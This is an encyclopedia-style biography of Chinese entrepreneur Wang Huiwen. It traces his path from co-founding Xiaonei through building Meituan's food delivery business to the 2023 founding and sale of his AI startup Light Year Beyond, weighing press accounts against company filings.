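# Wang Huiwen: a career from Xiaonei and Meituan to Light Year Beyond

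## Who is Wang Huiwen, and what did he build before Meituan?

Wang Huiwen (王慧文, born around 1979) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who co-founded the social network Xiaonei and the services company Meituan. Meituan began in 2010 with group discount vouchers and became China's largest food delivery platform. In February 2023, Wang started an AI company, Light Year Beyond (光年之外). He wanted it to become "China's OpenAI", a reference to the American company that makes ChatGPT. Meituan bought Light Year Beyond that June.

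Wang came to AI late. Before 2010 he built websites, and he built the best known of them with a friend from university.

### Tsinghua and the first projects

Wang Huiwen met Wang Xing, now Meituan's chief executive, on his first day at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1997, and the two soon became roommates. According to Lin's profile for the business site KrASIA, *After establishing Meituan as the biggest on-demand service platform in China*, both regularly finished among the bottom five in exams. They pooled their money to buy one computer for the dormitory. Wang Huiwen spent most of his time playing games and arguing with people online, while Wang Xing explored the web and thought up businesses. Both still graduated. Wang Huiwen received his bachelor's degree in electronic engineering in July 2001, according to Meituan's *Re-designation of Director* (2023), a stock exchange announcement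 containing his official biography.

The roommates then spent about three years apart. Wang Xing went to the University of Delaware for a doctorate in computer engineering, and Wang Huiwen went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences to study ocean acoustics, or how sound travels through seawater. Neither finished, though Wang Xing left Delaware in 2004 with a master's degree. TechNode (2019), paraphrasing a Chinese profile by He Jiayan, reports that Wang Xing grew bored when his supervisor went on sabbatical. Lin puts more weight on the internet craze he saw in America. He came home wanting to start an internet company but didn't know what kind, and he persuaded Wang Huiwen to drop out too.

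Lin repeats a conversation from that time but cautions that it is only alleged. Wang Huiwen asked whether Wang Xing could program, and Wang Xing replied that they could learn. The story is a little hard to take literally, since Wang Xing had just spent three years studying computer engineering.

The two men tried more than ten projects over the next year, by Lin's count. Wang Xing's early efforts included a general social network called Duoduoyou and a site for Chinese students abroad called Youzitu. TechNode also lists clones of Google Maps and of Evite, an American service for sending party invitations. Most of these ideas came from services that Americans already used and that nobody had yet made popular in China. It is unclear how much Wang Huiwen contributed to each project, since most accounts of the period focus on Wang Xing and mention his partners only in passing, if at all.

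### Xiaonei

Xiaonei (校内, "on campus"), the project that worked, opened in December 2005. Wang Huiwen and Wang Xing founded it with Lai Binqiang, a classmate of Wang Xing's from middle school.

Xiaonei's founders modeled it on Facebook, which was then less than two years old and still mainly a site for American students. Facebook's members used their real names and found one another through their colleges. This was a change for Chinese users. According to Renren's *Form F-1* (2011), the prospectus that Xiaonei's later owner filed before selling shares in New York, people in earlier online communities had used aliases, whereas a real-name network reproduced friendships that already existed offline. The founders also imitated Facebook's appearance, and TechNode calls the result a "pixel-for-pixel" copy.

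To keep out fake accounts, Xiaonei, a real-name network, at first admitted only visitors who connected from a college's own internet addresses. This tied each account to a campus and encouraged students to register as themselves. The site also gave "star user" status to profiles that looked genuine. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun recalled that as a new student in 2007 he had sent a friend request on Xiaonei to an account in the name of the actress Jing Tian. Wang Huiwen replied on WeChat that the account might well have been a fake. As 凤凰网's *王慧文：孙宇晨在校内网加的景甜可能是假的* (2026) reports, he called the star system very crude in both design and execution. He said an account got its star if the name and photograph looked real and the reviewer did not spot an obvious fake. Sun's story dates from after the founders had sold the site, but Wang was describing how the feature was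 originally built.

According to Lin, the site gained more than 30,000 users within three months, or over 300 a day. Lin does not credit any particular campaign for this growth. Restricting the site to campuses may have helped, because a social network becomes useful to a student once classmates have joined, and the founders could build up membership at one college before expanding to the next.

Meituan's biography of Wang calls Xiaonei China's first college social network. Wang helped found Meituan, so the biography is not an independent source, and the claim depends on what counts as a social network. Joseph Chen (陈一舟), the businessman who later bought Xiaonei, had started a student community site called ChinaRen in 1999. His company also ran 5Q, a well-funded campus network that competed with Xiaonei.

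They had very little themselves. A social network that charges its users nothing still has to pay for servers and bandwidth, and the bill rises with every student who joins. *校内、饭否 、美团、王兴、陈一舟* (2011), an essay that a member of a Chinese web forum reposted in May 2011, describes exactly this squeeze: the number of users jumped in 2006, and Wang Xing needed cash for equipment. He approached Sequoia China, a venture capital firm. According to the essay he came across as too young and unreliable, and Sequoia put its money into another company. TechNode has a more colourful version, in which he lost his one-page business plan on the way to the meeting and tried to write out a new one by hand in the taxi. The two versions fit together well enough, but a forum repost and a retold anecdote are thin evidence for what went on in that room, and neither places Wang Huiwen there. The outcome is better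 established. Lin, too, writes that the founders were inexperienced, failed to raise funds and had to sell because they could not afford to keep the site going. (Neil Shen, who founded Sequoia China, later sat on Meituan's board with both of them.)

The sale took place in October 2006, ten months after the launch, and Wang Huiwen left the same month. TechNode puts the price at $2 million.

When the founders sold Xiaonei for $2 million, its costs were rising with its popularity and no investor would cover them. The sale looks like a bad deal in hindsight, but the site's later growth happened under an owner who could pay for it. Xu reported in *Xiaonei*, an article for the University of Southern California, that by July 2007 the site was gaining 2,000 users on an average day, about six times the rate of its first three months, while logins at the buyer's own 5Q had collapsed. The new owner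 renamed the site Renren ("everyone") in 2009. By the end of March 2011, Renren had about 117 million activated users, and the company had taken in $76.5 million in revenue in 2010.

### One buyer, two names

Accounts of the sale differ on the buyer. Meituan names China InterActive Corp, which it says was later renamed Renren Inc. Lin and Xu name Oak Pacific (Oak Pacific Interactive in full), and 凤凰网 uses the company's Chinese name, 千橡互动.

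ChinaInterActiveCorp, Oak Pacific Interactive and Renren are names for the same group, as Renren's prospectus shows. Chen's business incorporated ChinaInterActiveCorp in the Cayman Islands in August 2005 and a second Cayman company, Oak Pacific Interactive, in February 2006. The following month, ChinaInterActiveCorp's shareholders swapped all their shares for shares in Oak Pacific, which made ChinaInterActiveCorp its wholly owned subsidiary. Oak Pacific was therefore the parent company when Xiaonei changed hands in October 2006. It renamed itself Renren Inc. in December 2010, after its best-known website.

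Meituan's wording therefore confuses two companies, since it was Oak Pacific that became Renren. The mistake is understandable, because VentureBeat reported the reorganisation as a simple change of name, and for anyone outside the group it more or less was. Chen ended up with the site either way, but the subsidiary may have signed the purchase contract, in which case Meituan is right about the buyer and wrong only about the renaming.

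VentureBeat's report also shows how unequal the two sides were. Chen's group employed 700 people and had already bought half a dozen companies. It had just raised $48 million from American and Chinese investors, about 24 times what Xiaonei cost by TechNode's figure. Chen said that the business was profitable and did not really need the money, but that it would help with further acquisitions.

### Did he work on Fanfou?

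In May 2007 Wang Xing launched Fanfou (饭否, roughly "eaten yet?"), one of the first Chinese microblogging sites and similar to Twitter. TechNode dates the launch to April 2008, but its article wrongly places his imitation of Twitter before his imitation of Facebook, and the 2011 forum essay supports the earlier year. Fanfou gained more than a million users. The authorities shut it down in July 2009, after riots in the city of Ürümqi, and it stayed shut until November 2010. Sina, a large web portal, began testing its own microblog, Weibo, a month after the closure, and by the time Fanfou returned, users had moved to other services.

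Wang Huiwen's role in Fanfou is uncertain. Some accounts credit the site to Wang Xing and the team that had created Xiaonei, and Wang Huiwen was one of that team's three founders. But according to Lin, the two men separated after Xiaonei was sold, and Wang Huiwen went to a housing website called Taofang while Wang Xing went to Fanfou.

Lin's version is the more specific of the two, but it omits a gap in Wang Huiwen's career. According to Meituan's dates, he left Xiaonei in October 2006 and started at Taofang in June 2008, and nothing is listed for the period between, which lasted more than a year and a half. Fanfou opened in the middle of that period, so he cannot have passed it up for a job at Taofang that he did not start until a year later. He may have been resting, trying out ideas that did not succeed, or helping his old roommate.

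Meituan's biography of Wang lists Taofang but not Fanfou, a far more famous site, which would be odd if he had co-founded Fanfou. The omission is much weaker evidence against a smaller role, because a biography of three short paragraphs could easily leave out a few months of informal work.

TechNode and *校内、饭否 、美团、王兴、陈一舟* both name Wang Xing alone as Fanfou's creator, but this is weak evidence that Wang Huiwen wasn't involved. Both also give Wang Xing sole credit for Xiaonei, where nobody disputes that Wang Huiwen was a co-founder.

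Wang Huiwen was probably not a founder of Fanfou, and there is no proof that he worked on it in 2007 or early 2008. There is also no proof that he worked on Hainei, a social network for office workers that Wang Xing opened in November 2007. Hainei shared Fanfou's servers and disappeared along with it. It is better established that Wang Huiwen had been at Taofang for a year when the authorities closed Fanfou.

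### Taofang

Taofang (淘房网), Wang Huiwen's first known company without Wang Xing, was a website for second-hand housing, meaning homes resold by their owners rather than new flats sold by developers. He worked there from June 2008 to October 2010, nearly three times as long as he had spent at Xiaonei, though it rarely gets more than a line in accounts of his career.

According to Meituan, Wang co-founded Taofang in January 2009, seven months after he started working there. He and his partners, whom Meituan does not name, probably spent those months preparing the site and then set up the company, but Meituan does not explain the order.

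Wang Huiwen left Taofang when Wang Xing, who had opened Meituan in March 2010, phoned to tell him to stop working on his own company and join Meituan. Lin dates the call to December 2010, but the company's official biography dates his departure from Taofang to October, which is the safer date. The move also put him in competition with Renren, which owned his first successful venture and had started its own discount site, Nuomi, that June.

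When asked in 2018 why he had followed Wang Xing a second time, Wang Huiwen said that Wang Xing was "an upright person" and that this was the most important foundation. In a farewell message to Meituan's staff two years later, he called sharing a dormitory with Wang Xing "one of the biggest pieces of fortune in my life".

Neither Lin nor Meituan says whether Taofang closed, was sold or continued without Wang.

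## What did he do at Meituan, and what did he teach after stepping back?

Wang Huiwen joined Meituan in late 2010, more than half a year after Wang Xing opened the site. The exact month is unclear because he said only "towards the end of 2010" in a 2017 talk to entrepreneurs, which the investment firm Source Code Capital published as *Wang Huiwen from Meituan-Dianping*.

Meituan calls Wang Huiwen a co-founder, although it was already selling in 28 cities when he arrived. *Annual Report 2018*, published under the name Meituan Dianping after the company merged with its rival Dianping, gives the same title to Wang Xing and Mu Rongjun, a former engineer at the search company Baidu, but credits only Wang Xing with founding the website. "Co-founder" therefore seems to mean an early partner.

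Wang brought at least one former colleague with him to Meituan. Chen Liang, who had helped found both Xiaonei and Taofang, joined in January 2011 and later ran the company's hotel and travel business.

### The group-buying war

A group-buying site sells vouchers for local businesses, such as a half-price dinner for two, and keeps part of the money. The business accepts a lower price in return for many new customers. Groupon had made the idea popular in America, and copying it took little more than a website and some salespeople. Lin counted over 5,000 such sites in China by August 2011, many of them spending investors' money on advertising and discounts.

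Vouchers are only useful near home, so a site had to hire a sales team and sign up merchants in each new city. How many cities to enter was therefore one of a company's biggest decisions. Wang asked about it as soon as he arrived, and thought at first that the business could work even in his hometown, Wafangdian, which ranked between 300th and 400th among Chinese cities.

By late 2011, Meituan operated in 94 cities. Four of its eight main competitors, including Dianping and Nuomi, were each in 25 to 30 cities, while the other four, including Lashou and Wowo, were each in 150 to 300.

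Wang explained the number in his talk. Meituan's managers ranked cities by how much business each could produce, and in the first half of 2011 they expected the contest to be settled within a year. Cities below roughly 100th to 150th place were too small to affect national market share in that time, but still took money and managers' attention. Beijing and Shanghai had plenty of business, but they had so many merchants that no company could sign them all, so a beaten rival could always find another restaurant. In a mid-ranked city, Meituan could sign most of the merchants worth having. Rivals that lost there tended to leave, and Meituan could then make a profit and spend it on competing in the biggest cities.

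Meituan allocated its staff accordingly, putting more than ten salespeople into cities such as Xiangyang and Handan, compared with 80 in Beijing and 60 in Shanghai. Wang conceded that the two largest cities needed far more people for their volume of business, and that the shortage was not entirely deliberate. Meituan had raised $62 million, while Lashou eventually raised $165 million and Wowo even more.

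Meituan also expanded into too many cities. It had reached about 90 when Wang Xing told Wang Huiwen that something felt wrong. They had just opened in Chifeng, which ranked around 200th. After a long argument, they closed operations in Chifeng and three other cities, Longyan, Ma'anshan and Yulin, in April 2011. Competitors spread the story that Meituan had run out of money, which was awkward because it was trying to raise funds. The sales team was also anxious until Lashou and Wowo began laying off staff that September.

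Investors were harder to convince. Meituan's directors lived in Beijing and Shanghai, where its service was weakest, and judged it by the restaurants they could find in its app. Some investors complained to Wang that they couldn't find any merchants they liked. Management put off board meetings for as long as it could. Wang said that spending heavily in the two cities would have pleased the board but would have meant building the product for venture capitalists instead of consumers.

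People outside the company later called this "encircling cities from rural areas", after Mao Zedong's military strategy. Wang rejected the label, arguing that the competitors in the most cities had collapsed first, which left Meituan against Dianping and Nuomi, which were in few cities. If Lashou and Wowo had survived instead, the same decisions would have looked like a strategy of concentrating on big cities.

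That's a good point, but it also applies to Wang's own account, which he gave six years later as one of the winners. His account is more believable because he admits that Meituan opened in the wrong places and had to retreat. That admission also qualifies Lin's description of "aggressive expansion". Lin adds that Wang watched the cash closely while competitors spent heavily on subsidies and marketing, though given the funding figures, he probably had little choice.

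Lin puts Meituan's market share at 52.4% in 2013 but does not say who measured it, so the figure is best read as "about half". Lin also counts at least 165 cities by then, while Wang spoke of about 100 between 2013 and 2015, though they may be counting different things.

### Building food delivery

Wang Xing next chose food delivery, travel and ticketing as specialised services to add to the general voucher business. In 2012 he put Wang Huiwen in charge of food delivery, with a very small team. The service began in 2013, according to HackerNoon's *The Platform and Data Strategy of Meituan*.

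Meituan entered food delivery late. Ele.me, the largest competitor, had been running for four years, and Baidu had money and a large audience to support its own service, Baidu Takeaway. More than 30 companies were already delivering meals, as Wang later told students at Tsinghua in a lecture translated in China Playbook's *Product Management Lessons by Meituan Co-Founder*. He first tried to buy some of them, because their engineers already knew things that Meituan would have to learn from scratch. He was open to paying in cash or shares, but they all thought the price was too low.

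Wang told them that only two or three companies would survive and that they wouldn't be among them. He recalled that they found him arrogant. Some came back later, willing to sell, but Meituan had by then built what it needed, so he turned them down. He suggested they try Alibaba, the e-commerce group, or, failing that, give up their own platforms and work as local agents or delivery contractors for the survivors. Some did this and stayed in business. This is only Wang's account, and it is rather favorable to him.

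The advice rested on a difference between taking orders and managing couriers. An ordering platform becomes more useful as restaurants and customers join, which favours a few big companies. But couriers become harder to manage as their number grows, which Wang called an "anti-network effect", so he expected the big platforms to hand much of that work to others. Meituan did so, and Meituan Dianping's *Annual Report 2019* describes how the company requires its delivery partners to set recruitment standards for couriers and train them.

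Lin credits Wang with cost control and features that competitors then lacked, including ratings and personalised recommendations. According to Lin, Meituan had 65.1% of the Chinese food delivery market by 2019. Meituan's annual reports for 2018 and 2019 and its *Annual Report 2020* show the scale of the business in Wang's last years there.

| Year | Group revenue (billion yuan) | Food delivery revenue (billion yuan) | Delivery orders (billion) | Revenue from new initiatives (billion yuan) |
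|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 2018 | 65.2 | 38.1 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| 2019 | 97.5 | 54.8 | 8.7 | 20.4 |
| 2020 | 114.8 | 66.3 | 10.1 | 27.3 |

Delivery brought in more than half of Meituan's revenue in each of these years, but little profit. In 2019 delivery earned an operating profit of 1.4 billion yuan, or about 0.16 yuan on an average order of 45 yuan. In 2020 the profit doubled to 2.8 billion, about 0.28 yuan an order. The division that sold restaurant vouchers, hotels and travel made a profit of 8.4 billion in 2019 on well under half of delivery's revenue.

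The two businesses were connected. People order lunch far more often than they book a hotel, and Meituan Dianping told shareholders that frequent food orders brought in customers to whom it then sold occasional services. Wang's division was therefore worth more to the group than its own profit suggests, though the accounts don't show how much more.

### Was delivery profitable by 2014?

Lin writes that food delivery became profitable in 2014, barely two years after Wang got the job. The annual reports make this hard to believe. Their figures begin in 2015, when the whole group lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.0 billion. It lost another 5.8 billion in 2016 and 19.0 billion in 2017. Meituan Dianping called 2019 the first year in its history with an operating profit.

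Delivery's gross margin is stronger evidence than these group losses, since a group can lose money while one of its divisions makes a profit. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, such as couriers' pay, but before marketing, research and administration. Delivery's was only 8.1% in 2017, when Meituan spent 32.2% of its total revenue on selling and marketing. To break even that year, three years after it had supposedly become profitable, delivery would have had to account for an unusually small part of that spending. Its margin rose to 13.8% in 2018 and 18.7% in 2019.

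The reports give no profit or loss figure for delivery in 2014, and Lin may have meant a profit on individual orders or in particular cities. If Lin meant the whole division, the claim has no support in the accounts and is probably wrong.

### Cars, bicycles and groceries for restaurants

In 2016 Wang Xing said that the Chinese internet had entered a second half, in which companies would have to go deeper into the industries they served and digitise their supply chains. He again put Wang Huiwen in charge. The 2018 annual report listed Wang Huiwen as a senior vice president responsible for on-demand delivery and "certain new initiatives".

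One of these supplied restaurants through an app called Kuailv, where owners could see current prices and stocks of ingredients and order them. Meituan hoped to combine the orders of many small kitchens, buy in bulk and pass on part of the saving. It also sold restaurant management software that connected the kitchen and the till to its online platform.

Transport was the other main venture. Meituan tested a ride-hailing service in Nanjing and Shanghai, and in April 2018 it completed its purchase of Mobike, a bicycle-sharing company. The reasoning was similar to that for food. People make short trips often, and each trip would give them a reason to open the Meituan app. Wang was the legal representative, the person who legally acts for a Chinese company, of both the main ride-hailing company and Mobike's Beijing company.

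Lin judges that the new ventures "performed respectably" under Wang, and cites revenue growth of 81.5% in 2019. That figure is correct, but the segment had an operating loss of 6.7 billion yuan that year and 10.9 billion in 2020, far more than food delivery earned. Lin also counts small loans among the ventures, whereas the 2018 report places financial services under Mu Rongjun. Wang ran only some of the new initiatives, and Meituan reported them together, so these accounts cannot show which gains and losses were his.

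### What was Meituan worth at its listing?

Meituan listed its shares in Hong Kong on September 20, 2018. Lin gives its market value that day as $4.83 billion, which cannot be right. The company received 28.5 billion yuan from the sale after expenses, or roughly $4.2 billion at the exchange rate then. If the whole company had been worth $4.83 billion, the new shareholders would have bought about 86% of it.

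A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation, because a value of $48.3 billion would be close to the "over $50 billion" in *Emerging from the shadows*, an undated article from the Swiss business school IMD. It's also possible that Lin or an earlier writer confused the money raised with the company's value.

The listing kept control with the founders through weighted voting rights. Wang Xing, Mu Rongjun and Wang Huiwen held Class A shares, which carried ten votes each on most matters, while ordinary investors had one vote per share. Wang Huiwen's 36.4 million Class A shares were about 0.6% of all shares and carried 2.96% of the votes. Wang Xing had 46.68% of the votes, so Wang Huiwen's influence on the company depended much more on his job and their friendship than on his vote.

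### Leaving daily management

In January 2020, aged about 40, Wang announced that he would leave the daily management of Meituan by December. In his farewell letter, he wrote that he had balanced work, family and health badly, and that he could not reconcile running a business with his many scattered interests. He was also afraid that habit and comfort would take over his life and that he would miss out on other things. He added that he had already been too lucky and ought to "know when to stop".

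Lin reports an industry consensus that this was an agreed step to make room for new managers and not the result of a quarrel, but does not name anyone who held that view. The timing does suggest preparation, since Wang gave up his position at the ride-hailing company in October 2019 and those at Mobike in December, shortly before the announcement.

After stepping back, Wang stayed on Meituan's board, and the company made him a lifetime honorary adviser and a special lecturer at its internal training university. Meituan still listed him as an executive director in April 2021, although that title normally goes to a director who also helps to manage the company. He kept the title until 2023. Remaining a director protected the extra votes attached to his Class A shares, because under the Hong Kong exchange's rules a holder who leaves the board can lose those votes. Whether this influenced him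 is unknown.

### The course at Tsinghua

Wang began teaching product management at Tsinghua, his old university, in September 2020, three months before his retirement took effect. The date comes from Tao's *PM Lessons by Meituan Co-Founder*, an instalment of the China Playbook newsletter. Tao translated and edited a compilation of the lectures that somebody had shared online. This account relies on that translation, not on a university page or official transcript, so the wording may have changed more than once since Wang spoke. Tao calls it a "Product Management course" but doesn't give an end date or the number of classes. Wang lectured and set questions for students to consider between classes.

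Wang spent much of the course on strategy, because he thought a product manager must know why a product should exist before deciding how to make it. He taught a standard marketing method, in which the manager divides the market into groups, chooses which to serve, and decides how customers should think of the product. He warned against treating these as a fixed sequence. If no group looks like a good target, the manager may have divided the market badly and should go back and divide it again.

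He also distinguished the *entry point*, the first group a product serves, from the *target market*, the group it is eventually meant to serve. Xiaonei entered through college campuses, but he said its target was everyone on the internet. His favourite example was Amazon, which intended from the start to sell everything and began with books. There were too many titles for any local shop to stock, books were cheap and easy to store, and early internet users tended to be educated people who bought them.

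Meituan's food delivery business followed the same method and also started on campuses. Delivery costs depend heavily on how close together the customers are. For example, a courier who costs 30 yuan an hour might make three deliveries across a city in that time, at 10 yuan each, or ten to neighbouring dormitories, at 3 yuan each. Students could also do the work part-time for modest pay, so Meituan didn't need its own fleet of couriers or a system to direct them.

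Choosing campuses also helped with investors. Daojia had already run its own couriers for four years, and Wang expected investors to ask why they should fund a latecomer to build the same thing. On campuses, Meituan could get many orders quickly and cheaply, then use them to train its organisation and show investors that the business worked before it entered the more expensive city market. This only postponed the cost of a delivery network. By the end of 2020, 9.5 million couriers had earned money through Meituan.

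Wang was less certain about how to weigh size against speed. He had his students compare Taobao, an online marketplace for other sellers, with JD.com, an online retailer with its own warehouses and deliveries. In his view, JD.com had the stronger advantages of scale, but Taobao had grown faster because it owned less. He compared network effects to Newton's law of gravity and speed to relativity, and said he didn't know which would win in general.

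He was more confident about market concentration, or how many companies share one stage of an industry. A company does best when it has many suppliers and customers but few competitors. But trying to force this can provoke other companies in the industry. When the travel agency Ctrip bought its rival Qunar in 2015, Wang said, China's few large airlines pushed for limits on agents' commissions and helped smaller agents grow. Wang was not a neutral observer, because Meituan also sold air tickets as an agent.

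Food delivery has since tested his rule that only two or three companies survive. The market did narrow to Meituan and Ele.me, which Alibaba now owns. But Faster Than Normal's *The Thousand Groupon War* describes how JD.com entered it in 2025 with heavy publicity. Alibaba merged Ele.me into Taobao to fight back. In June 2026, after a year of subsidies, a shareholder asked Wang Xing about Meituan's share price, which had fallen below its level at listing, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of Meituan annual shareholder meeting*.

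## How was Light Year Beyond founded, financed and sold within five months?

Wang had been retired for just over two years when he decided to work on AI in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start* (Yang, 2023) describes how his plan changed over three WeChat posts. On the evening of Saturday, February 11, he offered to invest $50 million in an existing AI team and join it, without asking for a salary or a title. A day later he wrote that he would no longer consider an existing company, because a great new era called for "a brand new life form". On Monday morning he announced that he would build China's OpenAI himself.

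According to Monday's post, Wang would invest $50 million for 25% of the company, valuing it at $200 million, and keep the other 75% for researchers he had yet to hire. Leading venture capital firms had made a nonbinding pledge of another $230 million for the next round. Gao, in *Former co-founder of Meituan enters the AI field*, named Source Code Capital and ZhenFund as the likely investors but noted on February 14 that none had signed formal documents.

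The company had existed on paper since July 2018, had registered capital of 1 million yuan, and was wholly owned by Wang, according to *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China* (Sun, 2023).

"I don't know much about AI, but I'm learning," Wang wrote, as translated in Yu's *Lightyears away*. He promised recruits that they would only have to worry about showing their talent. He would run the company's affairs and leave the research to specialists. TechNode's *Meituan co-founder aims to build Chinese version of OpenAI* (2023) reports that he had changed his social media profile from "learning crypto" to "learning artificial intelligence".

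### Why AI?

Wang at first gave little reason for entering AI. He said that he had to take part and that this was the only judgement he had so far reached about it. Lu and Liu (2023) report in *Meituan Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI* that in his recruitment notice he asked for people who were fanatical about AI changing the world, and people who wanted to make sure it benefited all of humanity.

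He gave another reason in an interview later that year, available here only as a one-sentence paraphrase in KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company's AI ambitions*. AI appealed to him more as an ambitious challenge with room for exploration and creativity than as a direct contest with other companies. This is consistent with what he had said about his scattered interests when he left Meituan, but less so with a plan named after a competitor.

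In April, Wang told Caixin that talent mattered more than capital in AI at that point (*Meituan Co-Founder Scouts Talent for ChatGPT-Like Venture*, 2023). This view suited him, because he had plenty of capital and was still hiring, but he seems to have meant it, since he had offered researchers three quarters of the company two months earlier.

Pan Helin, an economist at Zhejiang University, told Lu and Liu that Wang might be taking a chance by starting an AI business at that time. Pan thought that success in AI would depend on applications and their reputation among users, and that it was too early to know whether Wang's company could produce them. Wang's strongest area was applications, though. In his first round of hiring, he wanted only research and development staff.

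### Staff, software and money

On March 8, Wang Xing, Wang Huiwen's old roommate and Meituan's chief executive, wrote on WeChat that he would invest in the company's Series A, the first large round of outside funding, and join its board. Jiang's *Meituan CEO Wang Xing breaks social media silence* describes him as thrilled by what large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text) could do for productivity and curious about their effect on the world. Other translations say he was worried about that effect. He said he "has to support" his former colleague but did not say how much he would invest. Meituan's *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), the stock exchange filing on the later sale, puts his investment at $5 million.

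Later in March, Wang Huiwen wrote that the Series A had begun and that he now had two co-founders, one who knew infrastructure (the computing systems for training models) and one who knew algorithms. Pandaily's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Acquire OneFlow Technology* names two more recruits: Liu Jiang, a vice president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Ma Zhankai, who had developed the search company Sogou's Chinese typing software.

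The largest addition was OneFlow, a Beijing developer of deep-learning software. Yuan Jinhui, a former researcher at Microsoft Research Asia with a doctorate from Tsinghua, had founded it in 2017. Its main product was a deep-learning framework, similar to Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. These frameworks turn an engineer's description of a model into calculations and assign them to chips. A large language model is too big to train on one chip, so the framework greatly affects how much useful work a company gets from its hardware. OneFlow also sold a system for managing AI projects and rented out computing power for training.

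The deal was a share swap, according to Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Buy OneFlow Technology* (2023). Light Year Beyond owned less than half of OneFlow when the deal closed in April, although press reports called it an acquisition. Meituan's filing gives Light Year Beyond's stake as 46.52%. Yuan held 34.63% directly and most of a partnership that owned another 18.84%, so his total interest was about 52%. Meituan still describes OneFlow as controlled by Light Year Beyond, without explaining how. The two sides may have had a voting agreement.

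OneFlow lost 22.7 million yuan in 2021 and 19.2 million in 2022, and had net assets of about 570,000 yuan at the end of 2022. TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen's AI Venture Light Year* (2023) gives OneFlow an estimated value of 500 million yuan. If that is roughly right, Wang was paying almost entirely for software and for people who knew how to write it. With OneFlow's employees, Light Year Beyond had a staff of about 70.

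The Series A closed in May. According to a source cited in *China's Meituan Buys Co-Founder's AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023), it raised more than the rumoured $230 million. HongShan, the venture capital firm formerly known as Sequoia China, paid $28 million for 2.44% of the shares, which valued the company at about $1.15 billion, more than five times its February valuation.

There is very little evidence of what Light Year Beyond had built by then. In its filing, Meituan calls it "a leading AGI innovator" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do). Meituan also states there that, apart from OneFlow, neither of the two companies that made up Light Year Beyond had any operating activities. It gives this as the reason they had no profit or loss in 2021 and 2022, so it isn't evidence that the 70 people were idle in June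 2023. But neither Meituan nor the reporters who covered the sale mention a model, a paper or a demonstration. The Hong Kong financial site Finet (2023) contrasted the company with MiniMax, a Chinese rival that appeared to have developed its own models for text, speech and images. The documented technology was OneFlow's framework, most of which predated Light Year Beyond's AI work.

### Two changes on Meituan's board

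Wang was still an executive director of Meituan when he started hiring. On March 24, Meituan announced that he would become a non-executive director the next day because he wanted to give more time to his "other commercial and personal affairs". Meituan did not mention AI, but the announcement came four days before Caixin reported the OneFlow deal.

He also gave up his weighted voting rights, the extra votes attached to his Class A shares. He agreed to convert these shares one for one into ordinary Class B shares and not to use the extra votes in the meantime. Meituan expected the conversion to be finished by the end of April. Including share awards and options, he had an interest in about 0.89% of Meituan's shares, which had given him about 3.20% of the votes on ordinary matters. After the conversion, he would have roughly 0.5% of those votes, which is less than 0.89% because Wang Xing and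 Mu Rongjun kept their extra votes.

On June 8, Meituan sent shareholders the papers for its annual meeting, where they were due to vote on re-electing Wang to the board. On June 25, five days before the meeting, Meituan's *Resignation of a Non-Executive Director and an Authorized Representative* (2023) announced that he would leave the next day "due to personal health reasons". The company withdrew the vote, and Wang confirmed that he had no disagreement with Meituan.

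He could not continue at Light Year Beyond either. *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China* (Li, 2023) repeats a report by the Chinese technology site GeekPark that Wang told his team and investors about his health and contacted Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Meituan about possible solutions. Besides his ties to Meituan, he had been an independent director of Kuaishou, a short-video company, since 2021.

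### The terms of the sale

On June 29, four and a half months after Wang's post, Meituan agreed to buy all of Light Year Beyond, which consisted of two companies. The Cayman Islands company had received the foreign investors' dollars. The Beijing company held the stake in OneFlow and had borrowed 366,924,000 yuan by issuing convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

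For the Cayman company, Meituan paid $233,673,600 in cash, divided as follows.

| Seller | Owner or controller | Stake | Original cost | Received from Meituan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Age | Wang Huiwen | 76.72% | None, according to Meituan | Nothing |
| Qimai | Wang Xing | 0.43% | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| HongShan | Neil Shen | 2.44% | $28,000,000 | $28,000,000 |
| Other investors | Each held 5% or less | 20.41% | Not given | $200,673,600 |

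Meituan paid Wang Huiwen 1 yuan for the Beijing company and took responsibility for the bonds. It agreed to cover any shortfall in the company's repayment of them, up to the full 366,924,000 yuan, or about $50.5 million at Lu and Lv's exchange rate. The cash and the debt together came to roughly $284 million. Light Year Beyond had net cash of about $285 million, and Meituan said it had set the price with reference to that figure.

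TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder's AI firm Light Year* (2023) describes the $233.7 million as a refund to investors. That is right for Wang Xing and HongShan, who received exactly what they had put in. Meituan does not give what the others originally paid. On average, they received about 14% less per percentage point of the company than HongShan did, but they may have bought at a lower price.

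The table also shows that Wang's own holding company still had 76.72% of the shares, so he had apparently not yet transferred most of the 75% he had promised to researchers, and perhaps none of it. The researchers may have had options or written promises instead, which a simplified list of shareholders would not show.

Wang Xing and Neil Shen were on both sides of the deal. As directors of Meituan, they had a duty to its shareholders to avoid overpaying, but as investors in Light Year Beyond, they were among the people being paid. Getting their money back benefited them even without a profit, because the young company was losing its founder. Both therefore abstained when Meituan's board voted. The remaining directors, Mu Rongjun and three independent directors, found the terms fair and reasonable. Wang Huiwen had left the board three days earlier.

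Hong Kong's listing rules treat such a purchase as a connected transaction. Anyone who has been a director in the past twelve months counts as connected, so the rules applied to Wang Huiwen too. Meituan had to publish the terms but did not need a vote of independent shareholders, because the deal was less than 5% of Meituan's size on every measure the exchange uses.

### What happened to his $50 million?

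Press accounts treat Wang's $50 million as money he had invested. Read by itself, Meituan's filing suggests that he never put the money in, but it does not quite rule out that he did. It states that Wang "did not incur any such original acquisition cost as he is the founder" and records no payment to his holding company.

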